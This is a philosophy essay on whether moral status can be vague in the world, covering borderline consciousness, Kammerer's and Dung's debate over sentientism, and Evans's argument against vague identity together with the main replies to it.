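Schoenfield's argument covers vagueness in the principle, since the principle is moral. If nothing settles how much capacity for pain is enough for moral status, and this isn't because of our words or our ignorance, then morality itself is unsettled.

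If the ground of moral status is vague, the source of that vagueness matters. Suppose "can feel pain" is semantically vague, like "bald", so that it could stand for any of several exact properties of nervous systems, and on day 150 the being has only some of them. A robust realist thinks that moral facts do not depend on how we talk, so she cannot say that the being's moral status is unsettled merely because our word "pain" is. She has to ask which of the exact properties gives a being moral status. If one of them does, the being's status is settled, though we may not know what it is. If nothing settles which one does, the principle is vague after all.

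So for a robust realist, semantic vagueness in what grounds moral status cannot by itself make that status unsettled, but worldly vagueness can. If feeling pain is exactly what gives a being moral status, and it is unsettled in the world whether the being feels pain, then its moral status is unsettled in the world too.

### Does consciousness have borderline cases?

The most widely discussed ground of moral status is consciousness. In the relevant sense, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being (Lee 2025, *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*). Dung uses "sentience" for the capacity to have conscious experiences, and "sentientism" for the view that consciousness matters morally in itself.

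Jonathan Simon argues that consciousness has no borderline cases. He thinks that if a word is vague, a description of a borderline case can show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, someone told exactly how much hair a man has, and where, can see why he is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. But Simon thinks no description of a creature's body and behavior could do this for consciousness, because we can conceive of a zombie, a being physically just like one of us but with no experience. Whatever we learn about a creature's brain, we can still suppose that the creature is definitely conscious or that it definitely isn't.

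The argument assumes that zombies are really conceivable and that a case is borderline only if some description makes this evident to us. A philosopher who denies either assumption will reject the argument.

Michael Tye also denies that consciousness is vague. An experience can be faint, blurred or confused, but a faint experience is still an experience, and it is hard to conceive of a borderline case. But brains develop and evolve gradually, and the complex brain properties that scientists associate with consciousness are vague. Tye concludes that the smallest parts of matter already have a basic form of consciousness, so it does not appear gradually in brains.

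Eric Schwitzgebel defends the view that some creatures are borderline conscious by rejecting the alternatives, which are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line somewhere in what looks like a continuous range of creatures. He finds all three incredible if consciousness is part of the natural world. An epistemicist would not be persuaded by his rejection of a sharp line, since she thinks even "bald" has a sharp cutoff. In reply to arguments such as Tye's, Schwitzgebel says that we should not expect to be able to imagine what a borderline experience is like. Imagining what a state is like means imagining a definitely conscious state, so our failure to imagine a borderline one is no evidence that there are none.

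Schwitzgebel's reply seems right about imagination, but it doesn't answer all of Tye's point. We understand how a man can be borderline bald because we understand how baldness depends on hair. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how a brain produces experience, so nobody can explain what would make an experience borderline.

If Simon is right and consciousness alone is enough for moral status, then the being in the incubator gains moral status at an exact moment, when it first becomes conscious. It would then be less surprising than it first seemed that a single millisecond could matter so much, because the being would gain a point of view in that millisecond. Tye's version is less helpful, because a form of consciousness already present in the smallest parts of a zygote cannot distinguish the zygote from a child.

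Even if consciousness begins at a sharp point, that would not settle Manley's original question of when a developing human acquires a higher moral status than a cat. Cats are conscious too, so if the child counts for more, it must be because of something else, perhaps self-awareness or the ability to reason. These develop gradually whether or not consciousness does.

If Schwitzgebel is right, there may be a period of development in which it is unsettled whether there is anyone in the incubator to wrong. This vagueness could be in the world or in the word "conscious". *Ethical Implications of Indeterminate Cases of Consciousness* (2018) describes how the word could be vague. Theories on which consciousness requires some awareness of one's own mental states may fit our general beliefs about consciousness better than theories on which representing the world in the right way is enough, but fit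 our judgments about particular cases worse. If neither kind of theory does better overall, nothing may settle which property "conscious" refers to. A robust realist would then have to ask which of the two properties matters morally.

### The indeterminacy argument

Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, objects to treating sentience as a "magic bullet" that gives every creature that has it, and probably only those creatures, a special moral status. Dung reconstructs one of his arguments as follows:

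- P1: For many kinds of beings, it is metaphysically indeterminate whether they are sentient, which means that there is no fact of the matter.
- P2: If this is so and sentientism is true, then for many kinds of beings it is metaphysically indeterminate whether they have moral status.
- P3: It is not metaphysically indeterminate, for many kinds of beings, whether they have moral status.

It follows that sentientism is false. The argument for P1 assumes that consciousness is a physical process but does not seem like one when we attend to our own experience. Our concept of consciousness therefore misdescribes what it refers to, so it must get its reference from whatever physical process regularly occurs in us when we apply it to ourselves. Suppose this process is global broadcasting, in which the brain makes a piece of information available to many of its systems at once. A rabbit's brain has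 mechanisms that resemble ours in some ways but not others. Nothing about how we apply the concept to ourselves seems to settle whether the resemblance is close enough for the rabbit to be conscious.

Drawing on Jonathan Birch and David Papineau, Kammerer argues that even if global broadcasting is a natural kind, reference magnetism doesn't settle what our concept of consciousness refers to, because too many natural kinds fit the concept. In humans, broadcasting always occurs together with the particular neural process that carries it out, so our concept fits both equally well. A bird has no cortex, and an artificial system might broadcast information without having a brain. If our concept could refer to either the broadcasting or the neural process, it would be indeterminate whether such beings are conscious.

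P2 is straightforward if sentience is the only thing that gives a being moral status. If other properties can also do so, they might settle the status of a being whose sentience is indeterminate. Dung points out that sentience would then matter much less than sentientists usually think, since it would be irrelevant in most of the cases people argue about.

The case for P3 is that we need to know who has moral status to know what we ought to do. If no fact settles whether some beings are sentient, we could adopt a convention about which ones to treat as sentient, but our obligations would then depend on an arbitrary choice. Birch has looked for better rules for such cases and found none satisfactory. According to Dung, each rule blurs the difference between indeterminate status and definite status, or between indeterminate status and none.

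Although the argument is framed in terms of metaphysical indeterminacy, the vagueness it describes looks semantic. The rabbit's brain has a definite structure and does definite things, but it is unsettled whether a concept we apply to ourselves extends to it. Speakers who knew everything and had a perfect language could describe both the broadcasting and the neural process without finding anything unsettled, so by Barnes's test this vagueness is not a feature of the world.

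This weakens P2 for a robust realist. She can agree that nothing settles whether "sentient" applies to a rabbit and still say that the rabbit's moral status is settled, because morality attaches status to one of the two processes, or to both, whether or not we choose between them. She would have to give up or refine the slogan that sentience gives moral status. She might also find it hard to believe that so much could depend on whether a creature has the broadcasting or only the neural process.

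### Dung's defense of sentience

Dung accepts that borderline cases of sentience exist but denies that they are common. He argues that Kammerer's case for P1 depends on type-B physicalism, the view that consciousness is physical although nobody could work out facts about experience from physical facts alone. On that view, our beliefs about consciousness are too mistaken or uninformative to help determine what the concept refers to, so several physical processes remain equally good candidates for its referent.

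A type-A physicalist denies any such gap and thinks we conceive of consciousness in physical or functional terms, as we do memory or income. We believe, for example, that a creature that can report an object is usually conscious of it, and that a machine that merely looked up its responses in a huge table would not be conscious. Such beliefs can narrow the candidates. They can do this even if some are false, just as we can pick out water as a clear, odorless liquid even though muddy water is also water.

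Dung expects the remaining vagueness to be modest. If consciousness is a natural kind, it marks a real division in nature, so few if any actual species should be borderline.

We can reasonably hope that few species are borderline cases of consciousness, but this helps little with the incubator. Even if every adult rabbit and human were clearly conscious, each developed from a single cell that presumably was not conscious. If consciousness has borderline cases, every conscious animal may have been one for a time early in its development.

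Dung adds that modest vagueness in moral status should not worry a sentientist, partly because there is moral vagueness anyway, for example about how much someone ought to give to charity each month. However, this is vagueness about what someone must do, and Darryl's case shows that such vagueness can exist when everyone's status is clear.

Dung's stronger reason is that, if physicalism is true, any plausible ground of moral status has borderline cases. Some creatures only partly have preferences, for example, or rationality and reflection, which other philosophers take as the ground. So vagueness is no reason to prefer another ground to sentience. The only exception Dung mentions is the view that consciousness is itself a property in fundamental physics, which is close to Tye's position.

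P3 is also open to challenge. Dung says that arbitrary obligations are unacceptable to anyone inclined towards realism, but he grants that realism is logically consistent with many indeterminate moral facts. A realist such as Schoenfield already accepts that moral questions can be unsettled. She can deny that a convention would settle them, and so need not accept that our obligations are arbitrary. She could say that there is no fact about whether many animals count morally, although this would make it very hard to know how to treat them.

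### From ethics to the nature of consciousness

Dung's defense partly reverses the usual order of argument by using ethics to decide between theories of consciousness. He says that type-B physicalism, sentientism and the claim that moral status is mostly determinate cannot all be true, and he gives up type-B physicalism because it is the most contentious of the three. If the three claims really are inconsistent, it is reasonable to give up the one we have least reason to believe, even though it is unclear how our need for definite answers about animals could bear on whether physical facts explain experience. But the claim we have least reason to believe may be P3 rather than type-B physicalism.

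In *The metaphysical implications of the moral significance of consciousness*, Cutter (2017) asks what the moral importance of consciousness implies for metaphysics. Dung cites Cutter and Tye to support the claim that every high-level physical or functional property has borderline cases. Dung also notes that some philosophers derive vague consciousness from a set of assumptions in order to reject one of those assumptions.

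These ideas suggest an argument against physicalism. If consciousness gives a being moral status, and moral status has no borderline cases, then consciousness has none either. So if every high-level physical property has borderline cases, consciousness is not a high-level physical property. A physicalist could reply that moral status does have borderline cases, and that we have no better reason to deny this than to deny that "permissible" has borderline cases.

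Consciousness might be vague even if physicalism is false. Dung reports Michael Antony's view that consciousness is vague on any theory that does not place its physical correlate in fundamental physics, including dualist theories, on which consciousness is not itself physical. Suppose experience arises whenever a brain becomes sufficiently integrated. If "sufficiently integrated" has borderline cases, so will consciousness. A dualist who wants a sharp boundary needs a law of nature that makes experience begin at one exact degree of integration. Such a law is possible, but so far the only reason to posit it is the wish for a sharp boundary.

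### Theories without borderline status

On some moral theories, moral status is never vague. The precise utilitarianism that Schoenfield mentions could include the claim that a being has moral status if and only if it can feel pleasure. She stipulates that it is never vague which outcome contains the most pleasure, but this stipulation fails if it can be unsettled whether a creature feels anything, because it can then also be unsettled how much pleasure there is.

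Her other example is a purely scalar theory, which treats morality as a matter of degree. It would specify only how much each being counts, not whether any being has or lacks full moral status, so the phrase "full moral status" would mark no boundary. Kammerer similarly warns against replacing sentience with another property that divides creatures into two classes.

A scalar theory still requires comparisons between beings, and Dougherty points out that comparisons can be vague too. Alfred has 1,000 hairs spread across his head, Bert has 1,500 clustered above his ears, and it is vague which of them is balder. Similarly, one being might feel intense pain but have no wishes about the future, while another feels only faint pain but has many such wishes. If both features matter and nothing fixes their relative weight, it will be vague which being counts for more. A scalar theory avoids this only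 if it places every being on a single exact scale. Even then, there is a sharp answer to when the being in the incubator first counts at all only if its score rises above zero at an exact point.

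## Does Evans's argument show that the world cannot be vague?

If Schoenfield is right, a robust realist who accepts moral vagueness must place it in the world. The best-known argument that the world cannot be vague, which would rule this out, is in Evans's *Can There Be Vague Objects?* (1978). Evans starts from the ideas that the world itself might be vague and that vagueness can leave an identity statement, which has the form "a is the same thing as b," without a settled truth value. Someone who accepts both will think that there could be objects whose boundaries are fuzzy however we describe them, and Evans asks whether this is coherent. Moral status is a property rather than an identity, so his argument threatens worldly vagueness in moral status only if vague properties lead to vague identity.

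### The argument in five lines

An example from Williams (2008), who defends vague identity against Evans in *Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity*, makes the argument easier to follow. He imagines that Bob suffers a massive trauma that destroys his character, and that Bill is the person who emerges. Bill has enough in common with Bob, in body and mind, to make it plausible that he is Bob, but not enough to make it clear. Suppose that nothing settles whether Bill is Bob.

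In the argument below, *a* is Bob and *b* is Bill. The symbol ∇ means "it is indeterminate whether," ¬ means "it is not the case that," and λx[...] means "the property of being an x such that ..."

1. ∇(a = b). It is indeterminate whether Bob is Bill.
2. λx[∇(x = a)]b. Bill has the property of being indeterminately identical to Bob.
3. ¬∇(a = a). It is not indeterminate whether Bob is Bob.
4. ¬λx[∇(x = a)]a. Bob lacks the property of being indeterminately identical to Bob.
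5. ¬(a = b). Bob is not Bill.

Line 1 is the assumption that Evans wants to refute. Line 2 follows by property abstraction, the rule that takes us from "Kilimanjaro is tall" to "Kilimanjaro has the property of being tall." Line 3 is a premise that is hard to doubt, because Bob is certainly himself. Line 4 follows from line 3, since if Bob had the property in line 2, it would be indeterminate whether Bob is Bob. Line 5 relies on Leibniz's law, which says that if a and b are the same thing, they have all the same properties. Bill has a property that Bob lacks, so Bill and Bob are two people.

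The argument does not need a substantial notion of properties, so someone could accept it while doubting that "being indeterminately identical to Bob" is a genuine property. Williams suggests reading line 2 as the claim that Bill is one of the things that are indeterminately identical to Bob, and line 4 as the claim that Bob is not one of them. Heck (1998), in *That There Might Be Vague Objects (So Far as Concerns Logic)*, leaves properties out. If Bill were Bob, then since it is indeterminate whether Bob is Bill, it would be indeterminate whether Bob is Bob. But it is not indeterminate whether Bob is Bob, so Bill is not Bob.

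*Castles Built on Clouds* (Curtis and Noonan 2014), a defense of Evans, includes a version of the argument by Katherine Hawley that uses a property that can be stated without mentioning identity. Alpha steps into a cabinet that disrupts whatever makes someone the same person over time, and Omega steps out. If it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it is also indeterminate whether Alpha steps out. But it is determinate that Omega steps out, so Alpha is not Omega.

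### Does the conclusion contradict the assumption?

Evans says that line 5 contradicts line 1, but the contradiction is not explicit. Barz (2016), in *A Note on a Remark of Evans*, points out that both lines would be false if Bob were definitely Bill, so neither is the denial of the other. On a classical theory of vagueness, it might even seem that both could be true, if Bill is not Bob but nothing settles that he is not. To rule this out, Evans needs a way to infer "definitely, Bob is not Bill" from "Bob is not Bill."

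Evans cannot rely on the general principle that if something is so, it is determinate whether it is so. Heck shows that this principle would rule out all vagueness. For any claim, either it or its denial holds, and in both cases the principle implies that the matter is determinate. Evans would therefore not have needed to mention identity.

At the end of his paper, Evans suggests that the logic of "definitely" may be at least as strong as S5. S5 is a standard logic of necessity and possibility, in which whatever is possible is necessarily possible. The corresponding principle for vagueness is that if something is indeterminate, it is definitely indeterminate. Evans thought this would let him put "definitely" in front of each of the first four lines and conclude that Bob is definitely not Bill, which does contradict line 1.

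Barz finds a mistake in this remark. Evans calls "indefinitely" and "definitely" duals, meaning that they are related as "possibly" and "necessarily" are. Something is possible if it is not necessarily false, so something would be indeterminate if it were not definitely false. But then line 3, which denies that it is indeterminate whether Bob is Bob, would mean that Bob is definitely *not* Bob. Evans seems to have noticed the problem. According to a report that Heck cites, Lewis said that Evans had withdrawn the remark in correspondence.

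The remedy is to model indeterminacy on contingency instead of possibility. Just as a contingent claim is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false, an indeterminate claim is neither definitely true nor definitely false. With this definition, S5 completes the argument. Priest (2021), in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, reconstructs it roughly as follows. If it is indeterminate whether Bob is Bill, then it is definitely indeterminate. This indeterminacy implies that Bob is not Bill, so Bob is definitely not Bill. It is therefore not indeterminate whether Bob is Bill.

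Rather than rely on S5, Barz prefers to strengthen Leibniz's law so that if one thing has a property that another lacks, the two are definitely distinct. A critic could object that this ignores things that are distinct but not definitely distinct. Barz replies that this would beg the question, because it is indeterminate whether a and b are distinct exactly when it is indeterminate whether they are identical, and the dispute is over whether indeterminate identity is coherent.

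This reply does not justify the stronger law. Consider the property of being Bob. If Bill is not Bob, then Bob has this property and Bill lacks it, so by Barz's law they are definitely distinct. The law therefore implies that any two distinct things are definitely distinct, which is most of what Evans needed to prove. Someone who believes in vague identity can ask for a reason to accept the law without assuming that identity can be vague.

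S5 is controversial too, because it rules out higher-order vagueness, in which "borderline case" itself has borderline cases. Heck argues that if S5 governed "definitely," we could remove all vagueness from what we say by putting that word in front of it, and that someone who believes in vague objects has no reason to accept this.

Still, a believer in vague identity gains little by rejecting S5. Williams observes that line 5 is already a problem for the believer, whether or not it contradicts line 1. She wanted to say that nothing settles whether Bob survived, but now she has to admit that he didn't. If she has to say this about every supposed case of vague identity, her view is not worth defending, so she needs to find a mistake before line 5.

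### Imprecise names and Lewis's reading

The argument can go wrong in one well-known way. It is contingent that the number of planets is eight, since there could have been more or fewer. It does not follow that some number is contingently identical to eight, because eight could not have been any other number, even though the phrase "the number of planets" could have referred to a different one.

Vague names can behave in a similar way. Suppose many slightly different masses of rock are equally good candidates for what "Kilimanjaro" refers to, and someone names one of them "K1." It is then indeterminate whether Kilimanjaro is K1. But no mass of rock is indeterminately identical to K1, because K1 is definitely K1 and each of the others definitely is not. So line 2 does not follow from line 1. On this diagnosis, the identity statement is vague only because the name is imprecise, and the masses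 of rock can all have precise boundaries.

Commentators disagree about what Evans intended his argument to show. *Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity (2003)* describes two incompatible readings. On one, Evans deliberately gave an invalid argument to show that believers in vague objects cannot explain what is wrong with it. On the other, he meant the argument to be valid and to show that no identity statement is vague solely because the objects are vague.

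David Lewis defended the first of these readings in *Vague Identity: Evans Misunderstood*. Some identity statements are vague, such as "Princeton is Princeton Borough," where "Princeton" is an imprecise name. If Evans's proof worked for every pair of names, it would rule out such statements, so it must contain a fallacy. Someone who thinks vagueness comes from language can attribute the fallacy to the imprecision of at least one of the names. Someone who believes in vague objects can't give this explanation, because she thinks the names refer precisely and the objects themselves are vague. According to the University of Manchester's page on one of Lewis's letters, Lewis thought Evans was ultimately arguing for a semantic conception of vagueness.

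The choice between the readings matters less than it may seem. On both, Evans allows that identity statements can be vague when a name is imprecise, but challenges anyone who says they can be vague even when the names are precise. Heck explains why this challenge is hard to avoid. People who hold this view think that an identity statement can be unsettled because of the objects, not how we refer to them. They must therefore let "it is indeterminate whether" express something about the objects themselves, and this seems to be all that lines 2 and 4 require.

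Lewis did not think the argument would force anyone to agree with him. In the letter, he remarks that people can always escape refutation if they are willing to give up enough, so the important question is what each escape requires them to give up.

### Priest and contingent identity

Priest thinks that because Mount Everest, the Coral Sea and the European feudal period appear to lack precise boundaries, the burden of proof is on anyone who says that there are no vague objects. He describes a model in which these objects could be vague and Evans's argument fails, but he does not argue that they really are vague.

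In the model, a vague object is one that can be made precise in more than one way, as people could do to Everest by building fences around it in different places. An identity statement is true on a precisification if both objects have the same precise counterpart there. In an example adapted from Priest, early European explorers named the Australian land mass "New Holland" before they knew about Tasmania. Suppose that one precisification gives Australia and New Holland the same boundary, and another includes Tasmania in Australia but not in New Holland. "Australia is New Holland" is then indeterminate, because it is true on the first and false on the second, while "New Holland is New Holland" is true on both.

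Evans would conclude that Australia is not New Holland. In Priest's model this does not follow, because on the precisification where the boundaries agree, lines 1 and 3 are true and line 5 is false. Leibniz's law holds for ordinary predicates, such as "is dry," but fails for predicates that contain "it is determinate that," because whether these apply depends on what the objects are like on *other* precisifications. Logicians already knew of similar failures in logics of contingent identity, in which two things can be identical although they might not have been.

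Priest argues that Evans's talk of properties makes no difference. If having the property just means that the sentence is true, then Leibniz's law fails for the property as it does for the sentence. If we instead define the property as belonging to the object itself, one of the steps between sentences and properties already assumes the disputed law.

He also denies that his model makes only the names vague. Each name refers to the same vague object on every precisification, but the object's boundaries differ between precisifications.

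But the relation that Priest's model makes vague may not really be identity. Two roads can share a stretch without being the same road, and two vague objects could apparently share a boundary on one precisification without being the same object. Curtis and Noonan make a related complaint about Elizabeth Barnes's account, which also treats indeterminate identity as a kind of contingent identity. On that account, it can be indeterminate whether a is b even though a actually is b. They think this is not vague identity, because if identity itself were vague in some case, the two things would be neither actually identical nor actually distinct. Priest can reply that a statement is true without qualification only if it is true on every precisification, so "Australia is New Holland" is never both indeterminate and true in that sense.

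Priest also defines a stricter relation, which holds between a and b only if they are the very same vague object. Leibniz's law applies to this relation without exception, and whether the relation holds is never indeterminate. Anyone who takes "identity" to mean this relation will say that Evans was right about identity. But Everest can still be vague in the model, because it has more than one precisification even though it is definitely identical to itself and definitely distinct from everything else. Priest's best reply is therefore that an object can have a vague boundary without being vaguely identical to anything, and this reply does not depend on restricting Leibniz's law.

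### Williams and the two amoebas

Williams wants a reply to Evans that keeps classical logic, Leibniz's law and S5, and that does not attribute the vagueness to our words. He can therefore reject only the steps that go from a statement about a thing to the claim that the thing has a certain property. He agrees that these steps can fail only if a name is imprecise, but he denies that speakers are always responsible for the imprecision.

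What a name refers to depends on both what speakers do and what the world is like. When Macbeth says "that dagger," he does what is normally enough to refer to a dagger, but he refers to nothing because there is no dagger. Williams suggests that speakers could similarly do everything required of them to refer to one particular thing and still fail, because it is indeterminate in the world itself which thing that is.

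Williams's main example, which he works through in a draft of the paper, is an amoeba called Sue, who splits in two. People name the resulting amoeba that goes west "Sally" and the one that goes east "Sandy." Suppose that Sue survives the split, but that it is unsettled in the world which way she goes. Williams says that there are then two actualities, which are complete and precise ways for things to be, and that reality doesn't definitely rule out either. A statement is true if it is true in both.

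| | Sue goes west | Sue goes east |
|---|---|---|
| "Sally" refers to | Sue | The new amoeba |
| "Sandy" refers to | The new amoeba | Sue |
| "Sue is Sandy" | False | True |
| "Sandy is Sandy" | True | True |

It is therefore indeterminate whether Sue is Sandy. "Sue" refers to the same amoeba in both actualities, so Sue is indeterminately identical to Sandy. Line 3 of Evans's argument, that it is not indeterminate whether Sandy is Sandy, is true. But line 4, that Sandy lacks the property of being indeterminately identical to Sandy, is false, so it does not follow from line 3. If Sue goes east, Sandy is Sue, who has this property. If Sue goes west, Sandy is the new amoeba, which also has the property because it would have been called "Sally" if Sue had gone east.

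The same diagnosis applies to the cabinet. "Omega" names whoever steps out, so if it is unsettled in the world who that is, "Omega" is imprecise. It is definitely true that Omega steps out, but it does not follow that there is a particular person who definitely steps out.

No one could make "Sandy" precise by being more careful. People saw an amoeba to the east and named it, which is normally all that naming requires. "Kilimanjaro" is different if it is vague because speakers never chose among several exact masses of rock.

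Williams defends only the claim that the world can make identity statements vague, not that the relation of identity itself can be vague. In each actuality, every amoeba is either identical to another or distinct from it, and no pair is identical in one actuality and distinct in the other. A supporter of Evans could say that this concedes the main point. Williams answers that the argument interested us because of cases such as whether someone like Bob survives, or whether a fetus is the same individual as the later baby, which could matter to whether abortion kills a person. In these cases, we want to know whether something other than our language or ignorance can leave the answer unsettled, and his account allows that it can.

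This seems a good answer, but it shows only that Evans's argument gives us no *additional* reason to reject worldly vagueness. In the example, the name "Sandy" is imprecise because it is unsettled where Sue is, so someone who cannot make sense of an amoeba's location being unsettled in the world will not be able to make sense of the example either.

### Heck on vague objects without vague identity

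Heck accepts Evans's proof but denies that it rules out vague objects. To complete the proof, Heck adds a rule that lets us infer "definitely A" from "A." If A is true, it is definitely true, so the rule never leads from a truth to something untrue. But we may not use it on a supposition made only for the sake of argument, because that would let us prove that nothing is vague.

With this rule, anyone who asserts that it is indeterminate whether Bob is Bill can be led to contradict herself. So no statement of this form is true. It doesn't follow that it is always determinate whether a is b, as it would in ordinary logic, because we would have to apply the rule to a mere supposition, which isn't allowed here.

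An example shows how a gap can arise between these two claims. Suppose there are two precisifications, Loose and Strict, which differ about which precisifications are admissible. On Loose, a is not b, but both precisifications are admissible, so it is indeterminate whether a is b. On Strict, a is b and only Strict is admissible, so it is determinate whether a is b. "It is indeterminate whether a is b" is therefore true only on Loose, and "it is determinate whether a is b" is true only on Strict, so neither is true without qualification. The example needs higher-order vagueness, which is why Heck rejects S5.

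Evans assumed that someone who believes in vague objects must say that some identities are indeterminate. Heck thinks they need only refuse to say that all identities are determinate. This position resembles intuitionism in mathematics. Intuitionists think mathematical truth depends on what we can prove, so they do not accept that every mathematical statement is either true or false, but they also deny that any statement is neither.

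Heck thinks this reply requires a notion of truth that depends on what we are able to know, and that Evans's argument probably does show that vague objects are incompatible with realism about them. If so, a robust moral realist cannot use the reply, because robust realists think moral truth does not depend on what we are able to know.

Heck's position faces another difficulty, even for someone who does not mind giving up realism. Someone who holds it can never give an example of an indeterminate identity, since it would be untrue to call any identity indeterminate. But Bob's survival looked like a clear example. As Williams says, anyone who thinks it is indeterminate in the world whether Bob is Bill will probably think that this is *clearly* indeterminate.

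### Do vague boundaries make identity vague?

Priest and Heck hold that there can be vague objects even if no identity is truly indeterminate. Curtis and Noonan accept that Evans's argument does not rule this out by itself, but they argue that anyone who accepts vague objects must also accept vague identity.

Brian Weatherson gives an argument about a particle called Sparky at the edge of Kilimanjaro. Suppose Kilimanjaro is a vague object and it is unsettled in the world whether Sparky is part of it. Let "K+" name Kilimanjaro and Sparky together. If Sparky is part of Kilimanjaro, adding it changes nothing, so Kilimanjaro is K+. If Sparky is not part of Kilimanjaro, K+ has an extra part and is a different thing. So it is unsettled whether Kilimanjaro is K+. If both names are precise, Evans's argument rules out this kind of unsettled identity.

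According to Curtis and Noonan, someone who believes in vague objects and accepts Evans's proof can resist this only by denying that Kilimanjaro is definitely K+ if and only if Sparky is part of it. She must then also deny that things with exactly the same parts are definitely the same thing. This position is consistent but surprising, since it is hard to see what besides their parts could distinguish two mountains.

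Barnes and Williams have suggested another way out, on which "K+" is an imprecise name. They propose that there is a second vague object, dual-Kilimanjaro, which is just like Kilimanjaro except that it contains Sparky if and only if Kilimanjaro does not. "K+" refers to whichever of the two contains Sparky, and since it is indeterminate which one does, it is indeterminate what "K+" refers to.

Curtis and Noonan object that "K+ contains Sparky" would then not be definitely true, because neither candidate definitely contains Sparky. They compare "K+" to "the smartest child" when it is unsettled whether Mary or Jane is smartest. "The smartest child has brown hair" is definitely true only if both girls have brown hair.

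The comparison seems to favor Barnes and Williams. It is definitely true that the smartest child is smarter than the others, although it is not definitely true of Mary, or of Jane, that she is smarter than the others. Whichever girl we settle on as the smartest, "the smartest child" will refer to her. In the same way, "K+" refers to Kilimanjaro if Kilimanjaro contains Sparky and to dual-Kilimanjaro if it does not, so K+ definitely contains Sparky. The proposal's second mountain should worry us, because nobody had any reason to believe in it before.

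Curtis and Noonan's own argument concerns a different kind of vague object. In an example that goes back to Sydney Shoemaker, a flimsy walkway joins Alpha Hall, where Jones is lecturing, to Beta Hall, where Smith is lecturing. It is unclear whether the halls are two buildings or two parts of one. Someone who thinks that vagueness comes from language will say that we never decided what counts as a building. But a believer in vague objects could say that Jones's building is a vague object that definitely includes Alpha Hall and may or may not include Beta Hall, and that Smith's building is a vague object that definitely includes Beta Hall and may or may not include Alpha Hall. Jones's building and Smith's building are identical if the whole structure is one building and distinct if it is two, so it is indeterminate whether they are identical. If the descriptions "Jones's building" and "Smith's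 building" both refer precisely, Evans's argument applies.

Curtis and Noonan find it plausible that if mountains can have vague boundaries in the world, there can also be vague objects of this kind. They conclude that vague objects are impossible. But someone could accept vague mountains and reject vague buildings, or apply Williams's diagnosis to the two descriptions. If it is unsettled in the world whether there are one or two buildings, it may also be unsettled which object "Jones's building" refers to, however carefully we use the phrase.

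Each side has to give up something that initially seemed plausible:

| | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Curtis and Noonan | That objects such as mountains could have vague boundaries in the world |
| Priest | That Leibniz's law applies to what is determinately true of an object, or else that vague boundaries lead to vague identity |
| Williams | That a name is imprecise only if speakers have left its use undecided |
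| Heck | That a believer in vague objects must be able to say truly that some identity is indeterminate, and with it realism about such objects |

Williams's reply seems the easiest to accept for a realist who already holds that some things are unsettled in the world. If they are, we should expect that what some names refer to is unsettled too.

Even Curtis and Noonan do not conclude that indeterminacy always comes from language. They think it plausible that no mountain has vague boundaries, but that nothing we could do would make the word "mountain" single out one of the countless overlapping masses of rock. They call this indeterminacy ontic because the world does not provide a unique best candidate. By Barnes's test, though, it would not count as worldly, since all-knowing speakers of a perfect language could name each mass of rock separately and would find nothing unsettled.

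### From vague properties to vague identity

Someone could reject vague objects and still say that it is unsettled whether an object with exact boundaries has a certain property. Williams describes two arguments, one from Barnes and one from Hawley, that together suggest Evans's argument applies to this view too, although at first it seems not to.

Suppose it is unsettled in the world whether an atom partway through radioactive decay is still uranium. Barnes argues that, on some theories of what facts are, it is then unsettled whether the state of affairs of the atom's being uranium exists. Hawley argues that vague existence implies vague identity. Let A be the set of everything that is not a set, and B the set of everything that is neither a set nor this state of affairs. If the state of affairs exists, it belongs to A but not to B, so the sets are distinct. If it does not exist, A and B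 have the same members, which makes them the same set. Since it is unsettled whether the state of affairs exists, it is unsettled whether A and B are identical.

If these arguments work and Evans is right, then the world cannot be vague about whether something has a given property, including moral status. Williams says that anyone who counts being uranium among the world's basic properties would then have to accept an exact, inexplicable moment at which an atom stops being uranium. The alternative is to say that only the properties of the smallest particles are basic.

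We can avoid this result in at least two ways. One is to deny that states of affairs exist in addition to objects and their properties. If there is no such thing as the state of affairs of the atom's being uranium, its existence cannot be vague, and Hawley's sets do not produce a vague identity.

The other way out is to accept both arguments and apply Williams's diagnosis to the sets. The phrase "the set of everything that is not a set" refers to a set that includes the state of affairs in the actuality where the atom is still uranium, and to a set that excludes it in the other actuality. The phrase is therefore imprecise, although its meaning is clear, and Evans's argument fails for these sets as it did for the amoebas. This lets a realist accept unsettled properties, existence and identity statements without restricting Leibniz's law or giving up realism about truth.

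## What would it be for moral status to be unsettled in the world?

Evans's argument is about identity, but calling the being in the incubator a borderline case of full moral status is a claim about whether it has a property. In *What is ontic vagueness?*, Chibeni (2024) finds it puzzling that Evans assumed without argument that vague objects require vague identities. Chibeni also blames much of the confusion in the debate on a failure to distinguish vague objects from vague properties.

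Michael Tye suggested a way to separate vague properties from vague objects. Being 2,000 feet high is a precise property, although a mountain with a fuzzy base may be a borderline case of it. Tye therefore counts a property as vague only if something with sharp boundaries could be a borderline case of it. By this standard, full moral status can be vague even if the being in the incubator has an exact surface and an exact number of cells.

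Anyone who wants to use Evans's argument against worldly vagueness in moral status has to find an identity that would be vague if moral status were. Hawley's sets provide one, but only if states of affairs exist in addition to objects and their properties. One could look more directly at the property of having moral status, or at the being that has it.

### Is moral status identical to a precise property?

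Let M be the property of having full moral status, and let P be the precise property of having developed at least as far as the being in the incubator has on day 150. If M has no sharp boundary, it may seem unsettled whether M is P. Evans's steps then run as follows:

1. It is indeterminate whether M is P.
2. M has the feature of being indeterminately identical to P.
3. It is not indeterminate whether P is P.
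4. P lacks the feature of being indeterminately identical to P.
5. M is not P.

Someone who thinks the vagueness comes from language can reject line 2, because on her view "M" is an imprecise name, like "Kilimanjaro." Someone who thinks M itself is vague can't reject line 2 for that reason, but she can accept the conclusion. The same steps show that M is not the corresponding property for day 149, day 151, or any other precise property. M is therefore a further, vague property, as she already believed. She only has to withdraw line 1 and say that M is definitely distinct from P.

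Harold Noonan makes a similar point about objects, in a remark Williams quotes. Even if Evans's argument succeeds, Noonan says, it proves only that each vague object is determinately distinct from every precise object and from every other vague one. Williams thinks the argument threatens more than this, but his case for that relies on states of affairs and sets.

The reply depends on a view about when two properties are the same. On a classical theory, there is a first millisecond at which the being has full moral status, although nothing settles which. M then applies to exactly the same beings as some precise property, and if moral truths are necessary, the two properties match in every possible case. If properties that match in every possible case are identical, M is one of the precise properties, and it is unsettled which. This would be a vague identity of the kind Evans argued against.

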